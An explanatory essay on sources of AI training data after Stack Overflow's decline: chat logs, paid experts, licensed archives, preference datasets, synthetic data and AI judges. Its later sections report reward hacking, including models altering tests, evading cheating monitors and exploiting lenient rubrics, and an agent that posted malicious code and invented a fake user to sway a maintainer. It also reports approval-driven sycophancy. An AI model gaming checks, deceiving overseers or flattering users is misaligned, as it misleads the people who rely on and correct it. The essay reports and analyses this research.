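A developer who wants to know which of two ways of storing times causes trouble after a year of use has alternatives to waiting for an answer on Stack Overflow. They can search users' chatbot conversations, pay a programmer who has used both methods, license a forum's archive, or download a dataset researchers built for the purpose. People still supply the words and judgments in all four sources.

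It helps to compare these sources by whether they contain explanations and disagreement, whether anyone checks them, whether they are recent, and whether outsiders can use them. Stack Overflow's threads were full of explanations and open to everyone, but disagreement and checking were less consistent, and hardly any of the threads are recent now.

### What the chatbot companies may keep

OpenAI may train its models on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex unless they opt out (OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*). Sharing is on by default on the free, Plus and Pro plans, and opting out applies only to new conversations (OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*).

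Anthropic trains its models on consumer chats and coding sessions if the user allows it. According to its page *Is my data used for model training?*, it may also use conversations it flags for safety review, including to train the models that enforce its rules. The permission dates from 2025, when Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until 8 October to choose. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if the user refuses. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the 2025 change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained only on the chats of people who explicitly turned the setting on.

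If a user's Keep Activity setting is on, Google may train on their Gemini chats, and people review some of them. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, these reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. This review is the closest equivalent in a chat log to a second person's answer on a public site, but the user never sees it.

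At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button partly overrides a user's refusal to have their chats used for training. OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation. Anthropic may do the same, and stores the conversation for up to five years. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of the user's chats.

By default, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business customers' data, although Anthropic's page for commercial products, *Is my data used for model training?*, makes an exception for feedback. Many of the programmers who once answered questions on Stack Overflow now presumably use AI through an employer's account. Their conversations, which could be the most useful to AI developers, are the least likely to reach the training data.

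### What a log reveals about an answer

Suppose the Berlin programmer asks a chatbot why the two logs disagree, and it recommends `utcnow()`. The programmer might complain, click thumbs up or down, rephrase the question, or leave. In a coding session, the chat log may also show whether the tests passed and whether the programmer kept the change.

In this case the two logs now match, so the programmer presses thumbs-up and leaves. The timestamp fault appears months later and comes up in a different conversation, possibly with another company's chatbot. The first company has recorded a faulty answer as a good one. The asker in the public thread also accepted the faulty first answer, but a stranger then added a warning below it.

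Most users probably give no feedback, and their silence is hard to interpret because people leave both when they have what they need and when they give up. In an invented example, a chatbot solves 70% of problems, and 80% of the users it helps leave without giving feedback, as do 50% of the users it fails. Of every 100 conversations, 56 are successes that end in silence and 15 are failures that do. A silent ending therefore raises the chance that the answer worked from 70% to only 79%.

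Written replies provide more information, because users who complain often mention what went wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined such replies in public collections of conversations. Training on the content of the complaints improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer and more complex ones. The complaints were also more useful when the user's original question was well written, and Stack Overflow's strict rules on how to ask did produce clearer questions.

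### Why approval can reward flattery

A person who asks whether their plan is good usually hopes that it is. Suppose a fifth of such plans have a flaw the user cannot see. One assistant approves every plan and gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time. Another points out the flaws and gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time on sound plans but only 50% on flawed ones, for an average of 82%. Training on approval would favor the first assistant, even though it misleads a fifth of these users.

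In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people comparing two answers were more likely to prefer the one that matched the user's views.

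However, preference data does not always have this bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Community Alignment, a public dataset in which people choose the best of four answers. In the English part of the dataset, the chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of 9,432 comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%. For agreement with a user's mistake, the figures were 7.5% and 7.3%.

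In the same study, the chosen answer was the single most agreeable of the four in only 4.8% of cases. This is weak evidence that people avoid flattery, because about two thirds of the comparisons were ties, so many sets of four had no single most agreeable answer. The near-equal percentages are better evidence, but they may reflect how the researchers built the dataset, with answers that differ more in the values they stress than in how far they side with the user. Chatbot companies that collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary conversations don't have this protection against rewarding flattery.

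### Who gets to learn from the conversations

Chat logs are useful to a company in proportion to its number of users. If one user in a thousand writes a correction worth learning from each week, a company with 500 million weekly users gets 500,000 corrections a week, and a new company with 500,000 weekly users gets 500. The larger company can use its corrections to improve its product, which attracts more users. By contrast, both companies could have read the same threads on Stack Overflow.

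Researchers have tried to create public equivalents. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, and collected a million conversations. This gives outsiders real questions in users' own words. But people who accept these terms may ask different things from people who pay for privacy, and conversations with models from 2023 and 2024 are of little use for finding where current models fail.

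Visitors to LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. This collects judgments from many different people on fresh questions, and the site has published some of the conversations. However, voters don't give reasons, and only one person judges each pair. In 2024 the site analyzed its votes and found that longer and more heavily formatted answers won more often, so it began adjusting its rankings for style.

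Even this public site has given large companies a disproportionate share of its data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis. The imbalance results partly from the site's design, because each company sees the questions visitors ask its own models, so a company that enters more models sees more questions.

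### How companies hire experts

An industry now recruits people to write and grade answers for AI developers. Its best-known firms include Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. Angelo (2026) reports in Fortune that an AI interviews Mercor's applicants before staff review them. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), contractors sign non-disclosure agreements and may not know whom they are working for. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes Katya, who lost her job to ChatGPT and then joined such a project without learning whose model it was for.

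The advertised pay can be high. In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reports that Surge AI had offered startup chief executives and venture capitalists up to $1,000 an hour, while Mercor's contract work paid $20 to $185 an hour.

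These rates are a poor guide to what most contractors earn. Slashdot also reports that Mercor was paying out over $1.5 million a day, and Advisor Perspectives reports that Mercor pays around 30,000 people. That is an average of about $50 a day each, or half an hour's work at $100 an hour, so most of them evidently do this work occasionally.

Mercor's count of its experts must mostly consist of people who have signed up rather than people it is paying. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), the company's announcement of its latest funding, describes a network of more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the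 same documents, reports that about two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. Split among five million people, the contractors' share for those six months would be about $82 each.

The total is still very large by the standards of a question-and-answer site. Two thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, which buys around 4.1 million hours of work at an assumed $100 an hour. If each of the 3.2 million answers that Stack Overflow users wrote in 2015 took 20 minutes, they took 1.1 million hours in total. On these assumptions, a single company paid in six months for almost four times as much human effort as went into a year of answers at the site's height. So people are producing at least as much material for AI training as they used to, but they now produce it under contract, and hardly any of it is public.

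The industry was still growing in late 2026. Mercor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June, and investors valued the company at $20 billion in November (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Surge AI was valued at $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates, and its annualized revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion (Hornstein and Weinberg, *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*). According to PYMNTS, experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British site once known mainly for supplying volunteers to academic studies.

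But the supply depends on a few buyers. Makers of large general-purpose models provided 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. If those companies decide that software environments with automatic checks teach models more per dollar, they can stop paying for human judgments within a quarter. Mercor seems to be preparing for this, since it bought Deeptune, a startup that recreates business software for AI agents to practice on. It also expects model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

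A large customer can also take over a supplier. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Other AI companies reportedly cut back their work with Scale, presumably because they did not want a competitor to learn what they were training on.

### What experts write

Early contractors mostly picked between two answers. Experts now often write the question, a full solution and a rubric, a list of criteria for grading any answer to that question. Katya joined a project where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal responses and detailed checklists. Other experts write questions that current models get wrong, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam.

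A rubric for the Berlin programmer's question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points available | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the logs differ by an hour | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends a call that attaches a time zone | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Warns that converting a bare reading to a timestamp can go wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends `utcnow()` without a warning | −4 | −4 | 0 |
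| Total | 10 | −1 | 4 |

A developer can use such totals as a reward in training, usually with another model doing the grading. The totals are more informative than the votes of 14 and 41 because each point comes with a reason. The third criterion covers the commenter's warning, so a model trained on this rubric would learn that an answer can make the two logs agree and still be bad.

The expert has to know about the timestamp fault to write that criterion. On Stack Overflow, any reader who knew about it could point it out without being chosen in advance. The points are also one person's opinion. A second programmer might give more weight to the explanation, or decide that the second answer's remark about missing time zones earns the three points for a warning, which would raise that answer's total from 4 to 7. A developer who wants to know how far experts disagree has to pay several of them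 for the same question and keep their separate grades.

Some expert work does become public. For HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. Outsiders can read and criticize these criteria and use them to test other models. Rubrics like these don't have to be secret, but a developer who has paid $400 an hour for them has an obvious reason to keep them from competitors.

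Another weakness of paid work is that somebody has to think of the question. People posted on Stack Overflow because they were stuck, so their questions revealed problems that nobody had anticipated. Hired experts can imitate this by writing about problems they recently had at work, and Mercor's push to test AI agents on companies' actual workflows may bring in more problems of that kind.

### Do paid annotators use AI themselves?

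Many hired workers use language models to do their work, at least on cheaper tasks. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to shorten summaries of medical research. Using a detector of machine-written text and records of what the workers typed and pasted, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model.

In a follow-up study on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used AI when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking workers not to use it and disabling copy and paste cut the share roughly in half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. Summaries by people who had been asked not to use AI left out more of the essential information, so a customer who checks only quality would have preferred the AI-assisted ones.

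Those experiments are from 2023, and the workers were not vetted experts. An attorney earning $400 an hour has more to lose by cheating, and firms can monitor contractors more closely than Prolific monitors its participants. People paid by the hour also have less reason to hurry than people paid by the task. But a contractor could still have a model do the work and bill for the time, and models are now much better and their writing is harder to detect. There seems to be no public measurement of how often contractors at the expert firms do this.

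A programmer hired to write a rubric can ask a chatbot to tidy the wording and still supply the judgment. But if the chatbot chooses the criteria, the AI developer has paid for expert judgment and received a model's output to train on. This would be hard to notice, because the rubric would look competent and agree with other models' outputs.

### Licenses for old answers

Stack Overflow agreed to supply its content to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI that May. It did not publish the price of either deal. After the OpenAI announcement, some users tried to delete or deface their own answers in protest, and moderators restored the answers and suspended the users. That July the company began asking anyone who downloads its data dump to accept that the dump is not for training language models, although the Creative Commons license on the posts contains no such condition.

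Before going public in 2024, Reddit reported data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Google reportedly pays it about $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed an agreement with Reddit in May 2024. PPC Land reports licensing income of $36 million for one quarter, which was about 6% of Reddit's combined income from advertising and licensing.

AI developers spend far more on new expert work. Reddit would receive $72 million over two quarters at that rate, while Mercor alone took in more than eight times as much in six months. The comparison is rough, because Mercor passes most of its revenue on to contractors and the periods differ. It still suggests that developers find commissioned work more useful than old threads, or at least that they can get the threads more cheaply.

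In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic's bots had accessed the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it was blocking them. The claims concern breach of Reddit's user agreement and unfair competition, not copyright, which mostly belongs to the people who wrote the posts. Anthropic disputes the claims. If Reddit's argument succeeds, a forum's owner could let people read threads for free while charging AI developers for them, and a large company could afford the fee more easily than a university or a startup.

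A license gives access to what people have already written but does not lead anyone to write more. Reddit's agreements also cover new posts, which makes them more valuable as long as its communities stay active. A continuing feed from Stack Overflow would now give a customer very little new material. The payments go to the company that runs the site, not to the people who wrote the answers.

### Datasets built to record disagreement

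PRISM and Community Alignment are the main public attempts to record who prefers which answer. For PRISM, published in 2024, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked about their background and values. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, rated the competing answers and commented on them. Some conversations were about anything the participant chose, some about their values and some about controversial subjects (*MixDPO*, 2026).

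The main result was that a developer's choice of participants can change which model comes out best, because different groups raised different topics and preferred different models.

PRISM has few participants from most of the countries it covers. Its 1,500 people come from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, and Kirk and colleagues concentrated on Britain and the United States, where they recruited samples that matched the census. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset for several countries, criticizes PRISM for leaning strongly toward the West and lacking diversity in values. The makers of a rival dataset have an interest in making these criticisms, but PRISM's participant numbers support the one about geography.

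Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues at Meta and several universities released in 2025, covers fewer countries in more depth. It has almost 200,000 comparisons by roughly 3,200 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced it, reports that 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same set of answers, so researchers can see how their opinions differ.

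Before collecting the data, the team surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. This is a problem for the usual way of collecting comparisons, in which people choose between several answers from one model. Suppose 95% of a model's answers stress personal freedom and 5% stress family duty. The chance that four independent answers all stress freedom is 0.95⁴, or 81%. In those cases, someone who would have preferred an answer stressing family duty can't show it, and the dataset records a preference between four versions of the same view.

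The researchers therefore used "negatively correlated sampling", in which each answer makes similar answers less likely to follow. They did this by instructing the model to produce a set of answers that reflect different values. Models trained on choices between such answers learned people's varied preferences better. The technique is cheap, and it probably matters as much as the number of participants, since ten thousand more people choosing among four nearly identical answers would add very little.

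Ten judges per prompt is still a small sample. If 60% of the public prefers one of two answers, a random group of ten will fail to give that answer a majority 37% of the time. The dataset is more reliable for patterns across many prompts than for any single prompt.

Other researchers have already reused both PRISM and Community Alignment, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with ChatGPT's logs. *PLURAL* compares its own, newer dataset with the part of Community Alignment where people wrote their own prompts after being asked to talk about something important to them. That part alone has 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, while *PLURAL* has about 18,000 for each. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists SPICA, which combines scenarios from PRISM with new judgments from Democrats and Republicans, grouped by party and by whether they regularly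 took part in religious activities.

The only disagreement these datasets record well is ordinary people's disagreement about values. Most of the disagreement lost from Stack Overflow was technical, and a representative sample of Brazilians cannot judge which of two methods for storing times will cause trouble in a large project. The participants also choose between answers that models wrote and never reply to one another, so a participant may explain a choice in a comment, but nobody objects to it.

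### Combining the sources

A large developer could reproduce most of what a good thread contained by combining chat logs with hired experts. If its logs showed that many people were asking about a library released this year, it could hire five programmers who had used the library for months to answer the questions and criticize one another's answers. If it kept all the criticism, and not just an agreed answer, the result would probably be better than the average Stack Overflow thread, because somebody would be responsible for getting a second opinion. This seems practical at Mercor's scale, at least for subjects that many customers ask about.

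If an AI developer hired experts to answer questions, only that developer would have the answers. Another company would have to pay for the same work again, academics could not check whether the experts were right, and programmers with the same problem could get the explanation only through the developer's model. Rare problems would also be less likely to get answers than on Stack Overflow, where one interested volunteer was enough, because a company has little reason to hire several experts for a question that only a few users have asked.

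The table compares the sources as of late 2026. The entries for chat logs and hired experts describe common practice, which varies between companies.

| Source | Explanations | Disagreement | Checking | Recent material | Use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow threads | Many | Some, mostly technical | Voters and commenters, unevenly | Very little | Anyone can read them |
| Chat logs | Mostly the model's own, plus users' complaints | Between one user and a model | Occasional staff review | Constant supply | Almost none, apart from collections such as WildChat |
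| Hired experts | Many, including rubrics | Only if the developer pays several people and keeps their separate views | Paid reviewers, who may miss AI-written work | Available to order | Rare, as with HealthBench |
| Licensed archives | Many | Whatever the site's users wrote | Whatever the site's users did | As much as people still post | Free to read, but owners restrict use in training |
| PRISM and Community Alignment | Short comments on some choices | A great deal, mostly about values | Several people per prompt in part of Community Alignment, but no test of accuracy | Fixed when collection ended | Researchers can download them |

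## Can AI-written answers and AI judges replace human ones?

Chat logs, hired experts and licensed archives all depend on people. A developer can also try to do without people by having a model write the answers (synthetic data), a program check the results (a verifiable reward), or another model grade the answers (an AI judge). For the Berlin programmer's question, a model could write a hundred explanations of time zones in a minute. A test could convert a clock reading into a timestamp and compare it with the true time, and an AI judge could pick the clearest explanation.

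### Why rare answers disappear first

The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse, in which each generation of models gets worse because it learns from text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024, with rare content vanishing first. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), performance falls with each round of training until the model is useless.

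Suppose people have written 100 answers to a question, and two of them warn about an unusual fault. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new answers, each with a 2% chance of including the warning. The chance that none of them includes it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Each later model trains only on the previous model's answers and writes another 100. Once a batch lacks the warning, no later model can learn it.

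| Generations of AI-written answers | Chance that the warning has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 70% |

The warning disappears through bad luck in sampling, not because any of these models makes a mistake. An answer that 20 of the 100 people gave would almost certainly survive the first five generations. Even in a larger collection, a warning that appears only once has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, because each new batch contains one copy on average and often contains none. Real models also tend to give a narrower range of answers than people do, so a rare warning may start out even rarer.

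In this example each batch replaces the previous one, but developers have no reason to throw away Stack Overflow's archive. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) and proved, for a simple kind of model, that errors stay below a fixed limit if developers add each batch of generated text to the human text.

In the example, the two original warnings would then stay in the training text forever. The first AI-written batch would make up half of the text, the second a third and the third a quarter, so chance variation in each new batch would matter less. The variance added by each batch would be 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of what it would be if the batch replaced all the earlier text. These fractions add up to less than 0.65, however many batches are added. The warning could still become rarer, since ten batches without it would leave 2 warnings in 1,100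 answers.

Later research mostly supports this reply. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for data that follow a bell curve, collapse is inevitable when synthetic data completely replace real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a threshold ratio of human to synthetic data above which repeated training stays stable.

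The most pessimistic result seems to contradict both. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports an earlier proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. The proof is about models that stop improving as their training data grows, not models that get worse in every generation, though people call both "collapse". *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* uses a third meaning, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A developer who cannot get more human answers about a subject needs a different comparison, between adding synthetic text and adding nothing.

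Developers also select which synthetic text to keep. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025) argues that training on synthetic data at scale requires verification, a way to separate good text from bad. Models in general have improved while developers, including Motif 3's, used more synthetic text. The risk of collapse is therefore a good reason to preserve the human archive, but collapse is unlikely in models whose developers preserve it.

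Synthetic text has a more basic limit for new subjects. A model that has read a new library's code can explain both ways of storing times, but it cannot report which one caused problems after a year unless a person or program has used the library and recorded what happened.

### How a model learns from tests and proofs

Verifiable rewards let a model learn things that no human answer contains. For example, someone supplies a programming problem and a test, and the model writes eight programs. A computer runs the test on each program and scores it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two pass, the average score is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each score, so the two programs that passed each get a training signal of 0.75 and the six that failed each get −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed and less likely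 to write programs like those that failed.

If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be difficult but not impossible. Mathematics works the same way, with a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof) in place of the test. The model needs no example of a correct solution, which helps explain how models improved so much in both fields while forum activity declined.

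Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) points out that when AI agents write software, a test covers only the condition that somebody wrote into it. A test isn't affected by fatigue or haste, but a person still has to decide whether the result meets the real goal. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot confirm that the statement captures what the mathematician wanted to know, or that anyone will understand the proof.

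Tests can partly settle some trade-offs. A developer could simulate a company that opens offices in several countries, run each method of storing times through a simulated year, and count the failures. That would be better evidence than two programmers' opinions. But if one method fails less often and takes longer to maintain, somebody has to decide how many extra hours of work each avoided failure is worth.

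### Training for a high score

A model can also get a high score without doing what the developer wanted, for example by changing a test it cannot pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the documents published with recent leading models report such behavior. Developers can add a monitor that penalizes cheating, but this sometimes teaches a model to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect.

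Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, raised this concern at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he and Geoffrey Hinton warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code to a software project during a safety evaluation. When the human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable.

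The maintainer was an obstacle to the agent, not its grader, so the case is only indirect evidence that models game their grading. But it directly shows how public records of human judgment can become unreliable, because anyone who later collected that discussion as data would include support from a user who did not exist.

Replacing AI judges with people would not remove the problem, because a model can also learn to exploit the scores of a preference model trained on human votes. Christiano said in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

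### From written principles to rubrics

Training on AI feedback uses a model's judgments in place of people's. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles about avoiding harm. They had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers according to the principles, then trained it on the rewritten versions. The model then chose which of two answers better followed a principle, and the researchers trained a preference model on those choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

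General principles leave a lot to interpretation, so developers now often use a separate rubric for each question, like the one for the Berlin programmer's question. The reward is usually the share of the available points that an AI judge awards, according to *Rubric Dropout* (2026). Rubrics allow training in subjects where no program can check the answer, but the judge can be wrong about each criterion. For example, a weak judge may give an answer that only advises care with timestamps the points for the full warning, because it mentions the right topic.

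*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models learn to exploit this kind of leniency. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions with one AI judge, then had three leading models from other families regrade the answers. When the training judge was weak, much of the apparent improvement disappeared on regrading. Typical grading errors included giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion and treating implied content as stated.

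A stronger judge helped, but not where the rubric was incomplete. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the answers the model gave before training. The judges without the rubric were also AI, so they may have had mistaken preferences of their own. Still, even a judge that applies every criterion perfectly cannot penalize a fault the rubric doesn't list. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on rubrics tend toward flattery, self-praise and long-windedness, whereas models trained on automatic checks tend to exploit explicit rules.

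### Do AI judges agree with people?

Two studies from autumn 2026 give very different impressions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The three researchers and 13 models classified 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text was about taxes. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

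On the seven tasks where people agreed most with each other, their average α was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. On the other seven tasks, the average among people was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Human agreement was a fairly low standard for the models because the people were researchers who did not practice together or discuss difficult cases, as a trained team would.

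*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges did worse than people at rating software work. Earlier comparisons had often favored AI unfairly because they compared an AI judge with the median rating of a whole panel, in which individual quirks partly cancel out, but compared people with one another. This study instead compared each person's ratings with the median of the others. The table gives α for the best of three models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) on five of the study's nine measures.

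| What the raters judged | One person against the others | Best of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| How well a summary covers Java code | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| How well a summary covers Python code | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| How well a message describes a code change | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| How well a message explains the reason for the change | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| How readable code is | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The best model also scored below the human standard on the other four measures. The three models did not consistently improve on the older AI judges from the original studies, so AI models seem to have improved less at rating code than at writing it. All three models already have successors, which may do better. Two systems that combined several AI judgments did match people on readability.

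The studies probably reached different results because they used different tasks. Nakamura and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions and gave people and models the same written definitions. When they clarified the definitions for one task, agreement among people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to the new level. Rating a summary's quality from 1 to 5 leaves much more about the criteria unstated.

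Other measurements fit this explanation. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge decided whether answers broke specific rules. The AI judge agreed with a person 86.7% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. With so few comparisons, that gap could easily be chance. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each reply in a conversation. Where all five agreed, an AI judge's agreement with them was 0.93 for yes-or-no judgments but 0.63 for ratings on a scale. AI judges therefore look like good substitutes for people when applying a clear standard, but weaker ones when they have to work out the standard themselves.

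### Judging contested questions

AI judges can appear best where people disagree most. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's ratings of how well they covered the code had an α of 0.41 to 0.45 with the panel's median, while agreement among people was close to zero. But He and colleagues had selected those summaries because people disagreed about them, so their agreement was bound to be low.

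To test this, they removed one person from the panel, selected summaries that the other two disagreed about, and treated the removed person as the judge. That person also appeared to beat the panel, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. The model's apparent superiority came from how the researchers had chosen the summaries.

Models have some ability to recognize contested questions. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed with one another much more about texts that had divided people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), every model chose "hard to say" more often when three human annotators had disagreed. This ability could help a developer decide which questions to send to people, but it does not provide people's reasons or the proportions on each side. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion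 Uncertainty* (2026) found that models can identify the emotion in a text without reproducing how uncertain people are about it. It also cites other work in which models struggled to predict human disagreement.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined why AI judges disagree. They asked 21 models to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity and level of detail. After excluding two models that were strongly affected by the order of the answers, they found that judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities. For example, the 19 remaining judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans, but all of them found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers on insight found the other more insightful.

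The AI judges disagreed mostly about how much each quality mattered. One model put following instructions ahead of correctness, and another put empathy ahead of it. Seven people showed a similar pattern, agreeing on 92.8% of the qualities but only 57.6% of the winners in disputed cases. However, AI judges that picked different winners also agreed less about the qualities. They agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

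Cao and colleagues then kept each model's ratings of the qualities but learned new weights from existing preference labels and test criteria. Average agreement with those labels and criteria rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256. If people supply the labels, a few hundred choices may be enough to set the weights for one kind of question, far fewer than the millions of votes that Askell and colleagues used. But many disagreements remain at 72%, and different groups of people would need different weights.

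### Do AI judges favor their own answers?

AI judges have several known biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists preferences for answers in a particular position, longer answers, answers with a certain tone, and the judge's own writing. A developer can reduce position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Self-preference is harder to remove, and it is a particular problem when a company uses its own model to grade and train the next one.

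*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that AI judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are objective, such as whether an answer contains a comma. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to overlook a failure in their own answers than in those of unrelated models. If such a judge wrongly passed 10% of unrelated models' failures, it would wrongly pass more than 15% of its own.

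The most extreme result was for GPT-5, which was about 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures in programming tests as those of other models. But GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on these tests, at 97%, so the large ratio may reflect only a few errors on other models' work. The effect is easier to interpret for medical answers, where self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, enough to change a ranking. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The simpler validators for unanswered Stack Exchange questions had the same bias.

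LLM judges differ in whether they favor their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. A developer therefore has to measure each judge's bias against a standard other than that judge's own opinion.

### Stack Overflow for Agents

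In June 2026, Stack Overflow opened a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents to get AI agents to produce a public record of their own. To show why this record is needed, Stack Overflow (2026) gives the example of an agent in San Francisco that spends 20 minutes on a fault that an agent in London solved five minutes earlier.

An agent first searches the service for an existing solution. If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. A post can be a question about an unsolved problem, a "Today I Learned" post about a fault and its cause, or a "Blueprint" that describes a reusable design and its trade-offs. Other agents and developers who try the solution report what worked, what they had to change and under what conditions. These reports earn reputation, but writing the original post does not.

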